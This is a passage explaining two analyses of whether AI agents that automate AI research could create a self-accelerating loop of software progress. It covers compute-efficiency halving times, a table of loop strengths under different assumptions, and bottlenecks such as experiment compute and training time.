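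They base their estimate of the pace of software progress mainly on language models. The compute needed to train a model to a given level has halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one has halved about every four months. The first figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, and the second includes cheaper hardware, so they settle on a halving time of six months for both, which is a fourfold improvement per year.

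Full automation also changes the second factor in the feedback condition. One index point corresponds to about 15 percent more efficiency. If models also become 15 percent cheaper to run, the lab can run about 15 percent more agents, and in this scenario all the researchers are agents. Research effort therefore rises by about 15 percent, which is what the condition requires at a return of 1, before counting any improvement in the agents' quality. The next table changes the assumptions one at a time.

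| Assumptions | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift over 16 points, return to research of 1 | 0.56 |
| Full automation, return to research of 1 | 1.0 |
| Full automation, efficiency improves fourfold a year | 1.26 |
| The same, but labour has a weight of only a third | 0.42 |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much agents help now, whereas Eth and Davidson start from a system that replaces every researcher. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, and both could be right.

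The main dispute is about the last row. Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of human researchers, which may credit researchers with progress that came from more experiment compute. They reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency allowed twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, both inputs would double together and the loop would return to 1.26. But if useful experiments have to be as large as the latest training runs, better algorithms don't reduce the compute they need.

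Training time is another obstacle. If each new model takes three months to train, agents can improve at most four times a year, however quickly they find new ideas. A lab could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, though each model would then be less capable than it could have been. Eth and Davidson think that such workarounds could let progress keep accelerating.

Even then, the acceleration might be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would cut total compute by 45 percent, and making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress would be very fast at first and then stall until agents learned to improve the other process.
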